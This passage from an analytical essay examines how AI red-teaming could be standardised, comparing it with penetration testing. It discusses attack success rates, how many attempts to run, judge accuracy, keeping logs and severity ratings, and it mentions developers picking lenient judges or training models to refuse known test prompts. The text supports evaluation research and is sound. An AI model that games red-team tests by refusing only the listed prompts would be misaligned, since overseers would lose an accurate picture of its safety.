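| Tester competence | CHECK and CREST certify firms and people; card scanners must pass a trial | A list of skills, without a way to assess them |

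The guide leaves most of these decisions to the organisation that uses it. This is reasonable for a primer, but two firms could both follow the guide and produce results that nobody can compare.

OWASP's guide defines the attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial inputs that succeed. It recommends trying each input several times but doesn't specify whether an input that works once in 15 tries counts as a success, so a team could follow the guide and report either of the two numbers from the earlier example. The guide also postpones advice on thresholds and interpreting the metrics.

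Fifteen tries would usually catch a weakness that appears on one try in five, but would miss one that appears on 1% of tries about 86% of the time. In a chatbot with a million users, a 1% failure rate can still produce many failures. A standard could instead ask each developer to name the failure rate that would worry it and require enough tries to detect that rate. A team needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% weakness at least once.

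The manual may go further, since NeuralTrust lists "pass@k" among its metrics, alongside attack success rate, recall and false-positive rate. Pass@k normally means the share of tasks on which at least one of k tries succeeds, so the metric's name includes the number of tries. Reporting both pass@1 and pass@100 would have prevented the confusion between 1% and 63%.

OWASP quotes NIST guidance that links the quality of red-teaming to the team's background and recommends teams with expertise in the field where the system will be used. A team testing a medical chatbot, for example, would need people who can recognise dangerous medical advice. The passage doesn't include a qualification that would prove such expertise, and no single exam could cover medicine, law, security and dozens of languages.

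Buyers of AI red teaming have the same trouble as the clients in the British interviews. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many can't tell whether a supplier can test how a system behaves in practice or only runs a ready-made set of prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists warning signs and good signs for judging suppliers. Such a list can help buyers avoid the weakest suppliers, but it can't show whether two good ones would find the same problems.

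### What a standard could make more alike

A standard could help most by setting rules for how teams count and grade results. These choices cause very large differences, and fixing them takes little more than a written rule. Teams could report the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of requests that succeeded, and the number of attempts. A rule on attempts could have as large an effect as the counting rules for alerts about the medical records system.

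Grading will be harder to standardise, because a common judge would give consistent results that might still be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers first define what they are measuring, then choose success rates that can support the comparison they want to make, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report how accurate the judge is for each model and each attack method. To follow the last recommendation, a team needs people to label a sample of responses from every model it tests. The sample should include some responses that the judge passed as safe, so that the team can find harm the judge missed.

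A standard should also require teams to keep every response and the settings that produced it. The institutes could explain their disagreement only because they had logs to share. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. The existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse, so the team had to run new experiments.

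A standard should not improve agreement by dropping the behaviours that are hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ranked the behaviours in its test by how accurately judges could grade them, and keeping only the easiest 41 raised average accuracy to 70%. This is useful for comparing attack methods, but a safety test built this way would leave out subtle harms. The developer would then learn less from the reports, even though they agreed more. The paper mentions propaganda as a category that may be harder to judge than explicit violence.

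Standards are unlikely to have much effect on which weaknesses a team thinks to look for. Red teams that follow a common guide will probably still diverge, as the ten professionals on the university network did, because there are even more things to ask a model than there were machines on that network, which had 8,000.

Matching findings may be harder as well. When two penetration testers report the same flaw on different pages, developers can trace both reports to one piece of code, as they did for the medical records system. A language model has no such line of code, so two teams that obtained similar harmful responses in different ways may never establish whether they found one weakness or two. A standard could group findings by type of harm, so readers could at least see which types each team had covered.

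People will probably keep disagreeing about severity too, since professionals rate the same flaw differently even with CVSS's detailed rules. OWASP's four levels are much looser. Its "high" level covers "significant ethical or operational impacts", and two careful people could easily disagree about what is significant.

A standard could make lenient testing more common. Merchants who needed a certificate had a reason to prefer lenient payment-card security scanners, and AI developers who choose and pay their own red teams would have the same reason if they needed a low attack success rate to sell a product. If a standard sets the threshold but lets the developer choose the judge, the developer can pass by picking a judge that misses many successful attacks.

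### Is the comparison with penetration testing fair?

AI red-teaming is probably easier to make consistent than penetration testing, where much of the inconsistency persists because tests are expensive and no two are alike. A developer can give every red team an identical copy of a model that keeps no memory of earlier attacks, and each team can send thousands of requests overnight. If someone develops a better way to judge the responses, the teams can regrade the old ones without repeating the attacks.

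Detecting a 50% difference in the number of flaws that two penetration testing firms find would cost a client perhaps $360,000. Detecting a 50% difference between two AI models would cost far less. If one model misbehaves on 10% of requests and another on 15%, about 700 different requests to each would detect the difference four times out of five, provided grading is accurate.

That last condition is the argument's main weakness. Repetition removes chance variation but not systematic error. In the earlier example, a judge's mistakes gave two equally safe models attack success rates of 46% and 60%, and a million more tries would only make that false difference look more certain. The remedy is to have people label the responses, which is slow and expensive. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled only flagged responses because labelling the rest would have used up their budget.

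Outsiders also can't always rerun a test. The same researchers left out commercial models, partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice. They also found that sending harmful material to commercial models for grading often led to account suspensions. A standard could address both problems by requiring developers to keep a fixed version available to approved testers and not to suspend their accounts.

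Bulk testing also covers only the requests that somebody has written. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their criticism to red-teaming that looks for unknown problems, since one documented example is enough to prove that a problem exists. In that kind of red-teaming, a developer who hires several teams benefits when the teams' findings overlap little, as does a client who pools several penetration tests.

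But once one team has found a new weakness, every other team can measure it. NeuralTrust reports that OWASP's manual tells teams to turn each successful attack into a test that runs again whenever the system changes. If organisations shared these tests, red teams could agree on how often a weakness appears, even if only one of them had thought to look for it. The tests would become less useful over time, because developers can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer in general, just as vendors can tune a scanner to a practice site. Each new round would need some requests that the developer hasn't seen.
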